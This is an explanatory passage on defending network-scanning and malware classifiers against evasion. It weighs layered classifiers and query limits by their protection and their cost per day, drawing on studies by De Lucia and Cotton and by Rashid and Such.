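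### Layers with different features

A defender can keep both feature sets instead of replacing one with the other. De Lucia and Cotton (2020) did this in *A Network Security Classifier Defense* for a detector of network scanning, in which an attacker tries many ports (numbered entry points) on a computer to find open ones. The original classifier used the share of failed connections and the shares of traffic using two particular protocols.

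In a test by De Lucia and Cotton, a classifier correctly labelled all 57 scanning samples and all 51 harmless ones. After a mimicry attack it missed every scan, and its accuracy fell to 47%. De Lucia and Cotton then passed everything it had labelled harmless to a second classifier, which looked at how many ports a machine had contacted, how evenly it had spread its connections among them and how many of the ports had refused a connection. Together, the two classifiers caught all 57 disguised scans and raised no false alarms.

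The test is small, and the attack wasn't designed to evade the added classifier. But the new features were well chosen. A scanner has to try many ports, so the number of ports is close to a conserved feature, although an attacker could scan more slowly or split the work among several machines.

To illustrate the extra protection, De Lucia and Cotton suppose that an attacker needs 336 hours (14 days) to beat the original classifier and 672 hours (28 days) to beat the added one, for a total of 42 days. The total assumes that nothing the attacker learns from one layer helps with the other. At $60,000 a change, replacing the original classifier alone every 14 days would cost about $4,290 a day. Replacing both layers every 42 days would cost twice as much per change, but only about $2,860 a day. Because the attacker must get past both layers, a defender could instead replace only the added one,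 which would cost about $2,140 a day if each replacement took another 28 days to beat.

The defender must also pay to run and maintain every layer and to handle the extra false alarms. De Lucia and Cotton suggest saving money by using a random subset of the layers each time, though this would reduce protection. Layers that read the same raw data can also fail together, as those in PEberus did when attackers encrypted their malware.

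### Limits on queries

An adversary who learns features by testing a classifier can learn them only as fast as the classifier answers queries. Rashid and Such's attackers often needed about 100 queries to evade an Android malware detector. If a service allowed five test files a day, such an attack would take 20 days, and changing features every 20 days would cost $3,000 a day. An attacker with four accounts would need only five days, and changing features would no longer be worth the cost. The defender therefore has to limit both how many accounts one person can open and how many queries each account can make.

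Giving less information in each answer also helps. EvadeML needs the detector's numerical score to determine whether an altered file is closer to passing, so a service that returned only "malicious" or "harmless" would stop that version of the attack. It would only slow other attackers, since Rashid and Such's attack worked with verdicts alone. Strict limits on the number of files submitted also inconvenience honest customers who have many to check.

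Query limits work especially well with feature changes because they keep each new set of features useful for longer. They do not help a detector such as Drebin, which was designed to run on the user's phone, because nobody can count the attacker's tests there. Drebin also lists the features that contributed most to each verdict. An adversary could therefore start studying new features as soon as the update arrived. For such a detector, the defender would do better to spend the money on conserved features, more evenly distributed weights or another layer of defence.
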